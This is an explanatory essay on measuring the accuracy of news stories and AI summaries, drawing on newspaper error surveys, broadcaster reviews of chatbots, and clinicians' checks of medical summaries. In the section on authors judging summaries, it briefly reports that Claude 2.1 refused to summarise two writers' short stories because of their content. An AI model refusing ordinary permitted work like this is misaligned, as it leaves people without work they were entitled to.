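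Tillinghast's companion paper lists 18 factual complaints in which the source had given a specific correction and the reporter had replied. Eleven concerned facts about the source or information that the source had supplied, and the reporters conceded ten of them. The exception came from a man in a labour dispute who called himself a spokesman, while the reporter insisted that he was in practice the chief negotiator. Of the seven complaints about other matters, the reporters conceded only two, both about misspelled names. They stood by their figures for the size of an election victory, the number of shotguns that police were looking for and the years since a pay rise. Eighteen complaints are too few to give a reliable rate, but the pattern makes sense because it is hard to argue with people about facts such as their own names.

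Reporters also accepted complaints more often from sources with relevant training. A fire captain had said that bottle rockets were the main cause of fires started by illegal fireworks, but the newspaper called them the main cause of all fires in the area. Five sources with professional knowledge complained about lost qualifications like this one, and the reporters accepted three of the complaints. Five sources without special training in the matter complained about paraphrases, and the reporters accepted none. One of these sources said he had given $30 as the least a person could make in a day of looking for gold, not the average, but the reporter checked the notes and found that he had said "average" several times.

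Other sources disliked how a story made them look. One judge had forced a city to lift its ban on some fireworks. He agreed that the article was accurate and quoted him correctly, but objected that it made him seem indifferent to the danger of fire. He had received angry letters and calls.

An expert checking an AI summary can object from first-hand knowledge, professional opinion or personal interest. A midwife knows how many beds her ward had because she worked there. If the summary says that small maternity wards are less safe than large ones, she may disagree as a professional, but another midwife may agree with the summary. If it says that her ward had a poor reputation, she has a personal reason to object, though she may still be right. Her interest might also lead her to accept a false sentence that flatters the ward.

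It would help if experts wrote down the basis for each objection, because two errors that a midwife recognizes from first-hand knowledge are better evidence of how accurate the rest of the summary is than two sentences she would have written differently.

### Comparing the text with a record

Kocher and Shaw proposed checking stories against an official record instead of relying on a witness. The record could be a court judgment or a register of births. Because the researchers choose the record before they check the story, neither an offended source nor a defensive reporter can change the standard.

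The method fails where there is no record. A register could give the date the midwife's ward closed, but not whether the staff had expected it, and no register lists what a good article should have included. Records also change. In the San Jose election dispute, the newspaper reported a margin of 318 votes and the source said 480. The reporter replied that the figure had been correct when the newspaper obtained it. A checker using the final count would have marked the figure as an error, even though it matched the first count.

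This method is much more practical for AI summaries, because the reviewer has the source document, such as a transcript or medical notes, and can compare every sentence with it.

### Lists of errors in AI text

Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, use a simple scheme of this kind. They gave GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, both now very old models, the notes from 100 emergency visits and had doctors compare the summaries with the notes. They separate three kinds of error:

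- An inaccuracy contradicts the notes. One summary said that a test of eye movements was positive when it had been negative.
- A hallucination adds something that the notes don't contain, such as a follow-up appointment with a rheumatologist that nobody had arranged.
- An omission leaves out something relevant, such as a cut on the patient's left side.

An error is an inaccuracy if the summary contradicts a correct value in the notes, and a hallucination if it adds information the notes don't contain. This distinction can help locate the fault, since a contradiction suggests that the model misread something and an addition suggests that it filled in missing information.

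News answers draw on many web pages at once, so they need a longer list of error types. *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (Yezza, Fletcher and Verckist, 2025) sorts the problems that journalists found in the EBU study into 38 "failure modes". Besides invented facts and misread documents, these include wrong attribution, opinion stated as fact, outdated information and faulty sourcing, and one answer can have several of them.

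A summary can attribute a view to the wrong source. Gemini listed the Swedish broadcaster SVT among the critics of Hungary's prime minister, but SVT had only reported what critics thought. Copilot presented an opinion as fact when it stated that NATO membership provides the best security guarantees in modern history, citing an interview with a politician, Alexandr Vondra.

One example of omission is a ChatGPT answer about climate change, which said that researchers had analysed 219 extreme weather events in 2024 and that climate change had intensified 25 of them. Both numbers were in the cited page, so an expert who checked them one by one would have passed them both. But the answer left out that only 29 of the 219 events had enough data for a verdict. The reader therefore sees 25 out of 219 (11%) instead of the actual finding, 25 out of 29 (86%).

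Some of the journalists' complaints are closer to those of the San Jose sources. An evaluator from the Spanish broadcaster RTVE objected that ChatGPT had described a French politician as lacking "experience" when the cited page suggested that he lacked "preparation". The difference may be important, but another reader could call the wording a fair paraphrase. The evaluators were also judging how assistants used their own employers' journalism. SVT's evaluator was right to call the sentence about its supposed criticism "deeply troubling", but SVT was also the organization harmed by the error.

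The newspaper and AI categories match only in part:

| Newspaper surveys | Nearest category for AI text | Where they differ |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong name, number, date or place | Contradiction of the document, or an invented fact | A newspaper source judges from knowledge, an AI reviewer often from a document |
| No separate category | Unsupported addition | A newspaper source notices an addition only if it seems false |
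| Essential information missing | Omission of a fact or a viewpoint | Both depend on what the checker thinks the reader needs |
| Misquoted, or quotes distorted | Invented or altered quote, or wrong speaker | The original wording of an AI quote is often on the cited page |
| Overemphasis, underemphasis, sensationalism | Editorialising, or opinion stated as fact | Newspaper sources complain about weight, AI reviewers more about missing labels |
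| A figure that later changed | Outdated information | Reporters defended such figures, AI reviewers count them as errors |
| Headline wrong | No close match | Many AI answers have no headline |
| Misspelling | No close match | Yezza and colleagues list no spelling errors |
| No close match | Invented link or citation | Newspaper stories seldom carry references |

Invented citations can also harm the outlet they name. Gemini gave addresses for articles by the Norwegian broadcaster NRK that had never existed. NRK worried that readers who followed a dead link on a polarising subject would think it had quietly removed the article. A survey of sources would not catch a newspaper reporter who invented an informant, because the researchers would have nobody to send the questionnaire to, but anyone can try a link in an AI answer.

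### Faithful to the document, or true?

A summary can be faithful to its document and still be false. When asked what NATO does, Copilot said that the alliance had 30 members and that Sweden had not yet joined. This matched the 2023 CBC article it cited, but Sweden joined in 2024. Google's summary about microscopic bees in computers was also faithful to its source, but the source was an April Fools' joke.

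A statement can count as an error even though it may be true. Before Williams and colleagues gave the medical notes to GPT-4, software had removed details that might identify the patients. GPT-4 sometimes filled the gaps with guesses, and the reviewers marked 15 such guesses as hallucinations, more than any other kind. In one case it wrote "headache", which may be exactly what the doctor had written. In another it wrote that a patient's vertigo was probably due to a stroke, when the diagnosis was migraine. Both were hallucinations by the study's definition because the text GPT-4 received didn't support them.

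Researchers use the same terms, such as "hallucination", for errors under both standards. *CuraView* (2026), a system for finding hallucinations in hospital discharge summaries, compares each sentence with the patient's own records and not with general medical knowledge. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) counts a treatment recommendation as a hallucination if it contradicts medical evidence. If a doctor wrongly wrote that a patient with acute diverticulitis, an inflammation of the bowel, needed surgery, a summary that repeated this would pass by the first standard and fail by the second. *New sources of inaccuracy?* also judges claims by truth, or at least by the best available evidence, so it counts the bees as a hallucination even though Google's system had found them on a web page.

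Yezza and colleagues define accuracy as either agreement with known truth or a faithful account of the cited page. This definition suits readers, who are misled whether a summary states something false or misrepresents its source, but it is less useful for finding out what went wrong.

The midwife judges the summary by whether it is true, because she knows the ward and hasn't seen the source documents. If the summary gives the wrong number of beds, she can't tell whether the system invented the number or copied it from an inaccurate press release. An invented number would be a reason to distrust the system's other claims, while a copied one would mostly be a reason to distrust other claims from the press release. She could find out which it was by opening the cited page, if there is one.

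### How serious is the error?

Counting a wrong middle initial and a wrong diagnosis as one error each makes little sense, but few researchers assess how serious each error is. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting studies of medical summaries, cites a review of 30 such studies, only one of which analysed the risks to patients.

In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) grade the severity of errors in two steps. They recruited 50 doctors to examine 450 notes that GPT-4 had written from transcripts of medical consultations. The doctors called an error "major" if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected, and "minor" otherwise. The researchers then rated the possible harm on a five-level scale that combines the injury with the number of people affected. One patient's death ranks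 as "major" on this scale, and several deaths rank as "catastrophic". The researchers had an interest in the results because some of the instructions they tested came from their own product, but the definitions don't depend on that.

Asgari and colleagues report that 84 of 191 hallucinated sentences (44%) were major errors, compared with 286 of 1,712 omitted sentences (16.7%). They conclude that hallucinations are more likely to cause harm, which follows from their grading for a single error. But there were more than three times as many major omissions as major hallucinations, so a doctor who checks such notes only for false statements would miss most of the major errors.

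Williams and colleagues ranked the error types differently. A senior emergency physician scored each of GPT-4's errors for potential harm from 0 (none) to 7 (death). Inaccuracies averaged 0.70, omissions 0.67 and hallucinations 0.42. The definitions probably explain part of the difference. In the study by Asgari and colleagues, 30% of the hallucinations were "negations", which often contradicted what the patient or doctor had said. Williams and colleagues would have counted a contradiction as an inaccuracy. That leaves their hallucination group with milder additions, such as routine advice on when to come back to the hospital. The ranking also depends on one physician's scores.

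Newspaper sources and these doctors also rated different things. A source who gives a misspelled name a 6 may be expressing annoyance. The doctors judged what could happen to somebody who relied on the text, which is closer to what a reader of summaries needs to know. Yezza and colleagues use a related but coarser test, whether an issue could materially mislead the user.

### How often experts agree

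Researchers usually have a second expert check the same AI summary and a senior expert settle any disagreements. Nobody defends the summary the way 47 reporters in San Jose defended their stories.

In the study by Williams and colleagues, the two reviewers, both doctors, initially agreed 95.8% of the time on inaccuracies, 93.6% on hallucinations and 91.9% on omissions. These figures aren't comparable to the 22% of complaints that San Jose reporters accepted, because the reporters saw only passages that somebody had already marked as wrong, while the doctors' figures include all the places where neither reviewer saw a problem. When errors are rare, including those places is enough to produce high agreement. Two reviewers who each marked 5% of items at random would agree on 90.5% of them.

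In *CARE* (2026), a study of a system that flags errors in medical summaries, two clinicians checked one set of 228 sentences for hallucinations. They agreed that 214 sentences contained none and that 4 contained one, and they disagreed on the other 10. Their overall agreement was therefore 96%, but they agreed on only 4 of the 14 sentences that either had marked. They did much better on another set of 465 sentences, agreeing on 24 of the 36 that either had marked.

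Experts may find it even harder to agree on omissions, because they have to decide what a summary should have contained. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) describes software that searches a patient's notes for important sentences missing from an AI-written summary. Two clinicians separately judged ten candidates for each of 25 summaries. At least one clinician accepted 141 of the 250 candidates as real omissions, but both accepted only 71. The average summary thus had 5.6 omissions if one clinician's judgment is enough, and 2.8 if both must agree.

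The clinicians gave the same verdict on 180 candidates, or 72%, but some of that agreement could be chance. On average each clinician accepted about 42% of the candidates, and two people accepting that share at random would agree about 51% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, is the observed agreement minus the chance agreement, divided by 1 minus the chance agreement. It is 0 when experts agree as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Here it is (0.72 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51), or about 0.43.

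Lin and colleagues also tested a rival method in which GPT-5-mini rated each sentence's importance. The clinicians agreed with each other slightly more often about its candidates (73.6%), but kappa was only 0.18 because they rejected most of these candidates and would have agreed on about 68% by chance.

These clinicians hadn't treated the patients, and each candidate came with a short AI-written explanation that may have influenced them. The researchers also didn't include decoys (sentences that a good summary could safely leave out), so it is unclear how readily the clinicians would have accepted a harmless omission as a serious one.

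The same researchers gave two clinicians what should be an easier task: deciding whether each of 300 sentences from medical notes was stated in a doctor's summary, indirectly related to it or absent from it. The clinicians agreed on 81% of the sentences, with a kappa of 0.65. In 58 cases, they chose the same label and GPT-5-mini chose a different one. A third annotator, who didn't know who had chosen which label, chose GPT-5-mini's label in 26 of those cases, even though the clinicians had agreed.

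## How often do experts find errors in AI summaries?

Published error rates for AI answers and summaries run from under 5% to over 90%. The models differed in quality, but much of that spread comes from what the researchers counted and whom they asked to judge. The figures describe AI text from late 2023 to early 2026, and newer models have since replaced every model named in this section.

### The broadcasters' reviews

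In December 2024 the BBC gave ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity access to its website, asked them questions about the news and told them to use BBC articles where possible. BBC journalists who were experts in the topics reviewed the answers and found significant issues in 51% of them, as Owen (2025) reported for Nieman Lab. The share rises to 91% when minor problems are included, according to Digital Content Next's *AI assistants error prone when it comes to news* (2025).

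"Issues" covers much besides false statements. The rate for factual errors, such as a wrong number or date, was 19%. The Hill's *‘Significant inaccuracies’ found in AI-generated news summaries* specifies that this is a share of the answers that cited BBC content, which Owen leaves out. Some of the errors would be easy to miss. For example, Copilot wrote that Gisèle Pelicot discovered her husband's crimes against her because of blackouts and memory loss. She actually learned of them from the police, who showed her videos from his devices.

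The BBC and the EBU then repeated the exercise with 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries. The organisers started with questions that people had typed into search engines, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?". They kept the 30 for which the most broadcasters had published material an assistant could use, regardless of difficulty. Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, each broadcaster put these questions to the free versions of the same four assistants, opening with a request such as "Use NPR sources where possible". Broadcasters that normally block AI companies from their websites lifted the blocks for the test.

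A total of 271 journalists rated the answers without knowing which assistant had written each one. They rated accuracy, sourcing (whether the linked pages support the answer), the separation of opinion from fact, editorialising and context. For each criterion, they chose "no issues", "some issues", "significant issues" or "don't know". An inaccuracy counted as significant if it could materially mislead the reader. Project teams then checked whether the evidence supported each significant issue. Because they mainly checked issues already flagged, this step was more likely to lower the number of significant issues than to raise it.

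The EBU reports at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers, and some issue in 81%. Sourcing was the most common problem, with significant issues in 31% of answers, followed by accuracy (20%) and context (14%). These percentages come from 2,709 answers to the 30 shared questions. The total of more than 3,000 answers includes another 353 to questions that individual broadcasters added.

Including Gemini raised the overall rate from about 34% to 45%. Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers, compared with 30% to 37% for the other assistants. Nearly all of this gap came from sourcing, where Gemini had significant issues in 72% of answers. All four assistants had significant accuracy issues in 18% to 22% of answers.

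The choice of questions affected the results at least as much as the choice of assistant. Excluding sourcing issues, journalists found significant issues in 9% of the answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup and 48% of those about whether Trump was starting a trade war. The 2,709 answers are weaker evidence than their number suggests because they cover only 30 questions, with about 90 answers to each, and a different 30 could have produced a quite different rate.

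In the BBC's own results, the share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% of 362 answers in the first round to 37% of 237 in the second. Chance alone is unlikely to explain that drop, though it could explain the smaller one in significant accuracy problems, from 31% to 25%. Better models may be one reason for the improvement, even though the BBC used paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity in the first round and free ones in the second. The questions may also have been easier, because the organisers of the larger study had to set them further in advance and so included fewer about developing stories, which assistants handle badly.

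All the judges worked for organisations with a stake in the result. The EBU is negotiating with technology companies on behalf of its members, and its report argues that publishers need more control over how AI companies use their content. A high error rate supports that argument. Hiding the assistants' names prevented the journalists from favouring one product, but they could still have judged AI harshly in general.

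The raters' employers have an interest in the results, which is a reason for caution about the ratings for context and editorialising. It is much less of a concern for factual errors, which can be checked whoever employs the rater. For example, weeks after Pope Francis died, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini all named him as the current pope, and Copilot did so in an answer that also gave the date of his death.

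Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, is probably a more neutral judge. In 2026 its staff asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks and scored the answers by hand. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports mixed results. The chatbots answered many of the questions reliably, and none repeated the core misinformation around the more sensitive topics. But some presented old figures as current, or gave rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied to all of it. This verdict is milder than the EBU's, which was that assistants are still not a reliable way to get news, but the difference may be due to the newer models and different questions rather than the judges.

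### Same-day news with an answer key

Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, also used BBC journalism but found far better results for chatbots. For two weeks in February 2026, they collected each day's top stories from six BBC services, in English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. Gemini 3 Flash wrote 25 questions a day about each service's stories. Each was a multiple-choice question with five options about a single detail, such as the host city of a round of peace talks. Six chatbots with web search then answered all 2,100 questions.

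Gemini 3 Flash chose the right answer 95.6% of the time, Grok 4 95.0%, Gemini 3 Pro 93.7%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 90.4% and GPT-5 85.0%. GPT-4o mini, by then an old and small model, scored 69.0%. Suzgun and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from the narrow gap at the top, since Gemini 3 Flash had also written the questions.

Picking from five options is easier than writing an answer, partly because the options give clues. When the researchers turned web search off, chatbots still chose correctly 51% to 61% of the time, although the events had happened after their training and random guessing would have been right only 20% of the time. On one day in April, the researchers asked the questions both with and without options, and accuracy across the six chatbots was 87% with options and about 70% without. Accuracy fell by 11 percentage points for Gemini 3 Pro, 13 for Grok 4 and 22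 for GPT-4o mini.

Software scored the multiple-choice answers, and three language models graded the free-response answers by comparing them with the answer from the BBC article. No human expert graded any of the answers. All three models agreed on 95% of the items, which is reassuring for such a simple comparison.

The answer key is a bigger worry. A BBC Hindi article put the Indian share of the world's merchant mariners at 7%, while English-language pages gave 10% to 12%. A chatbot that answered 10% got no credit, but a journalist reviewing the same answer might have accepted it. Suzgun and colleagues attribute 33% of the wrong answers to cases like this one, in which the chatbot found a page on the right topic with different details. In another 9%, the chatbot found the right information but replied in a form the scoring software couldn't read.

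Other features of the test probably made the scores too high. BBC stories are easy to find on the web, and other outlets repeat them. The questions were also well formed, which real ones often aren't. For four days the researchers added a small falsehood, such as a wrong attribution, to questions from the US and Canadian service. Four chatbots that had scored 88% to 96% on ordinary questions scored between 19% (GPT-5) and 70% (Grok 4) on these. A reader who half-remembers a story could easily ask a question like that.

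Accuracy was also lower in Hindi (79%) than in the other five languages (89% to 91%). Chatbots answering Hindi questions cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), a summary by two of the researchers, adds that all the queries came from servers in the United States, which may have made this worse.

### Authors who judge summaries of their own work

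The nearest equivalent of a source survey for AI summaries is to ask the author of a text whether a summary got it right.

For *Reading Subtext*, Subbiah, Zhang and colleagues (2024) recruited nine skilled writers with a total of 25 unpublished short stories. Nobody had put the stories online, so no model could have learned about them in training. In the winter of 2023–24, the researchers had GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 70B summarise each story, though Claude refused two because of their content. The writers rated 44% of GPT-4's summaries as fully faithful to the story, compared with 30% of Claude's and 8% of Llama's.

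Subbiah and colleagues conclude that all three models made faithfulness mistakes in over half of their summaries. This slightly overstates the error rate, because a summary could miss the top mark for being "mostly accurate but some details aren't clear". The 56% of GPT-4 summaries that missed it therefore include vague ones as well as false ones.

Seven of the nine authors also marked individual errors, in 69 summaries. GPT-4's summaries contained 16 faithfulness errors, or about 0.7 per summary. Including vague passages, unsupported interpretations and lapses in coherence raises the average to about three. Of the 104 faithfulness errors across all the summaries, most concerned what characters did or felt, and only 9 concerned the time, place or setting. In one story, the line "The cold settled into me" meant that the narrator had died on a mountain top, but the summary said the narrator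 had decided to stay there.

Authors are ideally placed to catch a misreading like that, but they may also fault a summary for missing what they meant but didn't write, much as newspaper sources complained about emphasis. Language models were a poor substitute for authors, at least at the time. When the researchers had Claude 2.1 judge the same summaries, it rated 85% as fully faithful, while the authors rated only 27% that way.

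The press office of the journal *Science*, whose writers prepare short summaries of new papers for reporters, ran a longer trial with judges who were almost as close to the material. For a year from December 2023, the writers tested whether ChatGPT Plus could do the same work, using about 64 papers and three prompts for each. The writer who had already summarised a paper judged ChatGPT's versions of it. Eisenstadt (2025), in *Can ChatGPT Help Science Writers?*, concludes that ChatGPT Plus did not meet the team's standards.

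Abigail Eisenstadt, who led the trial, says in Grammar Girl's *What a ‘Science' magazine experiment says about the future of AI* that the average scores were all between 2 and 3 out of 5. The scores measured whether a summary was compelling and could pass as one of the team's own, so they aren't error rates.

In The Last Word on Nothing's *Why Science's press team won't be using AI to write releases* (2025), the interviewer asks whether it would have been fairer to mix the human and AI summaries and give them to an independent judge. Eisenstadt replies that the writers were short of time, and that an outsider wouldn't notice if a summary didn't mention that a study was done in mice. Judges who know the paper have the advantage of being able to catch such omissions. But the writers were comparing the software with their own work, at a time when people were asking whether it would replace them.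 They also nominated some papers because they expected them to be difficult, such as those full of jargon or on controversial subjects.

The complaints from the trial vary in strength. ChatGPT offered the title "Childhood obesity increases schizophrenia risk, new study finds" for a study that had found only a correlation, which any scientist would call an error. The writers also marked "groundbreaking" as inaccurate every time it appeared, until they told ChatGPT to stop using it. Overstatement doesn't seem to be limited to this trial, since Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* reports that six of ten models systematically exaggerated the claims of scientific texts.

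In a *Washington Post* test in June 2025, the columnist Geoffrey Fowler examined how well five chatbots understood a novel, medical research, legal texts and speeches by Donald Trump. Claude came first overall, according to Criminal Law Library Blog's *Which AI Really Gets It?*. Santa Cruz Works' *Which AI Bot Reads Best?* reports that ChatGPT did best on politics and literature but lagged on law, and that one expert likened Gemini's account of the novel to a clueless book-club summary. No chatbot scored above 70%. Like the *Science* scores, these are grades for quality, so a score of 70% doesn't mean that 30% of what the chatbot wrote was false.

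### Doctors' reviews and human-written summaries

Reviews of medical summaries come closer to an error rate per claim, because doctors usually check the text sentence by sentence. The counts by Asgari and colleagues average about 0.4 invented sentences and nearly 4 omissions per GPT-4 note.

Two 2026 studies fit the same pattern. In *CARE*, between 2% and 8% of the checked sentences contained invented information, depending on the set and on whether one clinician's objection was enough to count. Lin and colleagues found 2.8 to 5.6 omissions per summary. A doctor who checked a random sentence from such a summary would probably find it correct, even though the summary had left something out.

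Suzgun and colleagues cite a much higher rate for medicine, from a study in which 30% to 50% of individual statements may have lacked adequate support. Support here means backing from the linked pages, so a doctor might still accept many of those statements as true.

None of these rates shows whether a person would have done better. In CJR's test, most of the chatbots beat human writers at short summaries of local government meetings, but their long summaries included far fewer facts than the human ones. The writers at *Science* preferred their own work even in summaries of 250 to 350 words. However, a specialist's summary of a research paper is probably harder to match than a summary of a council meeting, and the *Science* team tested none of the "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering.

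Eisenstadt and the host of Grammar Girl also discuss a much larger comparison that OpenAI published in 2025. Professionals in 44 fields compared AI and human work on more than 1,300 tasks. They rated the work of Claude, the best performer, as equal to or better than the human work 47.5% of the time. Summaries were only part of the work they compared, and they judged overall quality, not accuracy. Eisenstadt suspects that some of them could recognise the AI versions by their style.

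### Why the rates differ

| Study | Date of the AI text | Models | Judges | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subbiah and colleagues | December 2023 to January 2024 | GPT-4, Claude 2.1, Llama 2 70B | Nine authors | 56% to 92% of summaries not fully faithful |
| *Science* press office | December 2023 to 2024 | ChatGPT Plus | Writers who had covered the same papers | Average scores between 2 and 3 out of 5 |
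| BBC | December 2024 | GPT-4o in ChatGPT; Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity | BBC journalists | 51% of answers with a significant issue |
| EBU | May and June 2025 | GPT-4o in ChatGPT, Gemini 2.5 Flash; Copilot, Perplexity | 271 journalists | 45% of answers with a significant issue |
| Suzgun and colleagues | February 2026 | Gemini 3 Flash and Pro, Grok 4, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5, GPT-4o mini | Software with an answer key | 4% to 31% of multiple-choice answers wrong |

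The rates fall over time, and better models must account for some of that. By the time the EBU published its report in October 2025, the free version of ChatGPT had moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5. But the newest study is the only one in the table that asked for a single fact at a time, which makes a large difference even when models are equally good.

Suppose each claim in an answer has a 95% chance of being right, and errors occur independently. An answer with 12 claims, close to the average Xu and colleagues found in Google's summaries, would have a 54% chance (0.95¹²) of being entirely right and a 46% chance of containing at least one error. The 46% figure is close to the EBU's 45% only by coincidence, since many of the significant issues the EBU reported concerned sourcing, and real errors tend to occur together. Still, the calculation shows that a system could get 95% of single questions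 right and produce a faulty answer nearly half the time.

Gemini's results show how much depends on what the judges look for. Gemini was by far the worst assistant in the EBU study, but Gemini models took first and third place in the audit by Suzgun and colleagues. The two studies tested different models, and Google may well have fixed some of the problems with links, since Gemini 3 Flash gave at least one link in 98% of its answers. But Suzgun and colleagues gave no marks for good sourcing, which was where Gemini had fallen behind in 2025, even though its accuracy was about average.

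### 45% of answers and half of newspaper stories

In surveys between 1936 and 2005, sources found errors in 41% to 61% of newspaper stories. The EBU's 45% for AI assistants falls within that range, but this alone doesn't show that the assistants are about as error-prone as newspapers.

The two studies used different thresholds for an error. A newspaper story counted as faulty if its source ticked any box on the form, even for a misspelling, whereas an AI answer counted toward the 45% only if a journalist thought the problem was significant. The American survey's 61% is better compared with the 81% of AI answers that had an issue of any kind, and on that comparison the assistants look worse than newspapers.

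But the 81% includes faults that the newspaper forms didn't cover, especially links that don't support the sentence they're cited for. Comparing only factual accuracy reverses the result, because 20% of AI answers had a significant accuracy problem and 48% of the American stories had a factual error. This comparison is also unfair because the newspaper figure includes trivial errors, and nobody has published the share of those stories with an error that could materially mislead a reader.

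Newspaper sources could recognise errors only in the parts of a story they knew about, and many never replied. The journalists in the EBU study, by contrast, could follow the links and look things up, and they rated 98% of the 2,760 answers that the study could have produced. These differences probably left more errors uncounted in newspapers than in AI answers.

The samples also differ. Maier and Meyer's researchers took every eligible local story until they had enough, so their 3,287 returned stories covered thousands of different events. The EBU's answers covered 30 widely reported topics, so assistants had plenty of material to draw on. Local matters such as the closure of the midwife's ward, which were the main subject of the newspaper surveys, appeared only among the EBU's optional extra questions, which the 45% figure excludes.

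A fairer comparison would have the same reviewers rate both human and AI answers. The broadcasters could have journalists answer some of the 30 questions, with links, and mix their answers with the assistants' before the review. The share of human answers marked as having a significant issue would then show how much of the 45% is due to strict reviewing rather than AI.

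## Can a summary be wrong in its details and right about the story?

Even a system that gets 98% of its claims right can make at least one error in 45% of its summaries if each summary contains 30 claims. This assumes that errors are independent, meaning that a mistake in one claim doesn't change the chance of a mistake in another. The chance that all 30 claims are right is then 0.98³⁰, or 55%.

If p is the claim error rate and n is the number of claims, the summary error rate is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which rises quickly with length. At a claim error rate of 2%, 18% of summaries with 10 claims contain an error, and 87% of those with 100 claims do. Calculating the claim error rate from the summary error rate requires knowing n. A summary error rate of 45% implies a claim error rate of 2% for 30-claim summaries but nearly 6% for 10-claim ones.

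The formula also assumes that errors are independent, which may not be true of real errors. The newspaper surveys can be used to test this assumption because they recorded both the average number of errors per story and the share of stories with any error.

### Errors that come in groups

In the survey of 14 American newspapers, sources marked an average of 1.36 errors per story. A story offers many chances for error, each of them unlikely to produce one, so if errors were independent, the number per story would follow a Poisson distribution. About 26% of stories (e^−1.36) would then have no errors, and sources would have found errors in the other 74%. In the table that Stray reproduces, they found errors in 61%.

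The stories with errors therefore averaged 2.2 errors each, more than the 1.8 expected by chance. The San Jose survey shows the same pattern. Tillinghast counted 0.91 errors per story, which by chance would put at least one error in 60% of stories, but sources found errors in only 47%. In all six other surveys in the table, the share of stories with errors is also lower than chance predicts, by between 8 percentage points (Charnley) and 24 (Berry).

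Because errors tend to occur together, it is risky to infer their number from the share of faulty texts. Someone who knew only the 61% and assumed that errors were independent would have estimated 0.94 errors per story in the American newspapers, nearly a third too few.

Some of the clustering probably comes from the stories themselves. A reporter who misunderstands a planning dispute can get the cost, the parties and the likely outcome all wrong. Errors would also cluster in longer stories even if every claim were equally likely to be wrong. But length explains little of the clustering in San Jose, where the share of stories with errors rose only from 40% for short stories to 63% for long ones. If errors had fallen at random within each length group, with medium stories somewhere in between, the average could hardly have exceeded 0.66 errors per story. Length can't explain the actual average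 of 0.91 unless some of the long stories were very long.

This may be partly due to the form. The American questionnaire had separate boxes for misquotations and distorted quotes, so a source could count a single bad quotation twice.

Differences in how strict the sources were would also produce this pattern. If all the American stories were equally accurate, but half the sources were lenient and marked an average of 0.38 errors per story while the other half were strict and marked 2.34, the overall average would be 1.36 and 61% of stories would have at least one marked error, as in the survey. Sources do seem to vary in strictness. Porlezza and colleagues note that Blankenburg found sources less critical of reporters they knew personally. In the Swiss survey, the newspapers with fewer factual errors also had milder ones on average, which could be because the newspapers were better or because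 their sources were more forgiving.

A survey with one respondent per story can't separate these explanations. The figures for Google's AI Overviews come closer, because Xu and colleagues applied the same procedure to every summary. They found 11% of claims unsupported, with about 13 claims per summary. If errors were independent, about 22% of summaries would have had support for every claim, but 42% did. Differences in summary length explain some of that gap, but differences in strictness between human judges can't explain any of it. So AI errors, or at least unsupported claims, probably cluster in particular summaries.

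### How serious the errors are

On the sources' seven-point severity scale, factual errors averaged 2.8 in the United States and 2.5 in Switzerland, and subjective errors averaged the same. These low averages suggest that most errors in newspaper details do little damage, but a low average can still include many severe errors. For example, the average would also be 2.8 if sources had rated 70% of errors a 1 and the other 30% a 7.

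In the 2009 Irish study, only 3.4% of the 134 sources who responded rated the errors they found as serious or very serious, although the researchers' own check found errors in about half of the items. Both results can be right if errors are common but mostly trivial. However, the stories the sources rated may have differed from those the researchers checked. Some of the 134 sources may also have found no errors, in which case the 3.4% understates how often sources who did find errors considered them serious.

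The Swiss sources rated wrong names the most serious factual error (3.6) and gave wrong headlines only 2.4. For readers, a wrong headline is often more serious, because it may be all they remember of the story. Someone reading about a warehouse fire learns the same thing whether the fire captain is called Keller or Koller.

Porlezza and colleagues also asked sources how credible each story was, which is closer to a judgement of the whole. The more severe the errors that sources marked, the less credible they tended to rate the story. The correlation was −0.46 for factual errors and −0.62 for subjective ones in the United States, and −0.39 and −0.49 in Switzerland. (A correlation of −1 would mean that one rating fell in exact proportion as the other rose, and 0 would mean no such relationship.) Squaring the American figures shows that severity was associated with 21% of the variation in credibility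 for factual errors and 38% for subjective errors. Wrong details mattered to the sources' overall opinion but left most of it unexplained, and faults of emphasis and omission mattered more.

### What scientists thought of the whole article

Surveys of science news offer a more direct comparison, since some asked scientists to judge the article as a whole. *Science, Mass Media, and the Public* (Tichenor, 1971) describes a study of 73 science articles in metropolitan newspapers, each quoting a single scientist. Of those scientists, 94.5% called the article "generally accurate". Only 58.9% said the same of science news in general, so they weren't lenient judges.

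A few years later, James Tankard and Michael Ryan asked scientists to look for specific errors in stories about their research, and only 8.8% of the scientists found none. The two surveys covered different articles and scientists, so they don't show that the same stories were both accurate overall and full of errors. Still, either many scientists will accept an article that contains mistakes, or science reporting became dramatically worse between the surveys. The first seems much more likely.

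In Chang's (2013) *新聞媒體如何建構科學真實* ("How the news media construct scientific reality"), coders compared Taiwanese news stories about health research with the original papers, looking for wrong or missing facts about who did the research, when, where, on whom and how. The scientists who had done the research rated the stories for misinterpretation and overall accuracy. Of the objective faults the coders checked for, Chang singles out missing information about research methods as a predictor of a low overall rating. The other predictors were all misinterpretations: wrong inferences, too much emphasis on how unusual a finding was, and conclusions broader than the study supported.

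The result for misinterpretation is a little weaker than it looks, because an annoyed scientist could give low marks for everything. The finding about missing methods doesn't have this problem, because the coders worked separately from the scientists. It also makes sense that methods would matter, since a reader who doesn't know that researchers tested a drug only on rats will draw the wrong conclusion from an otherwise accurate article.

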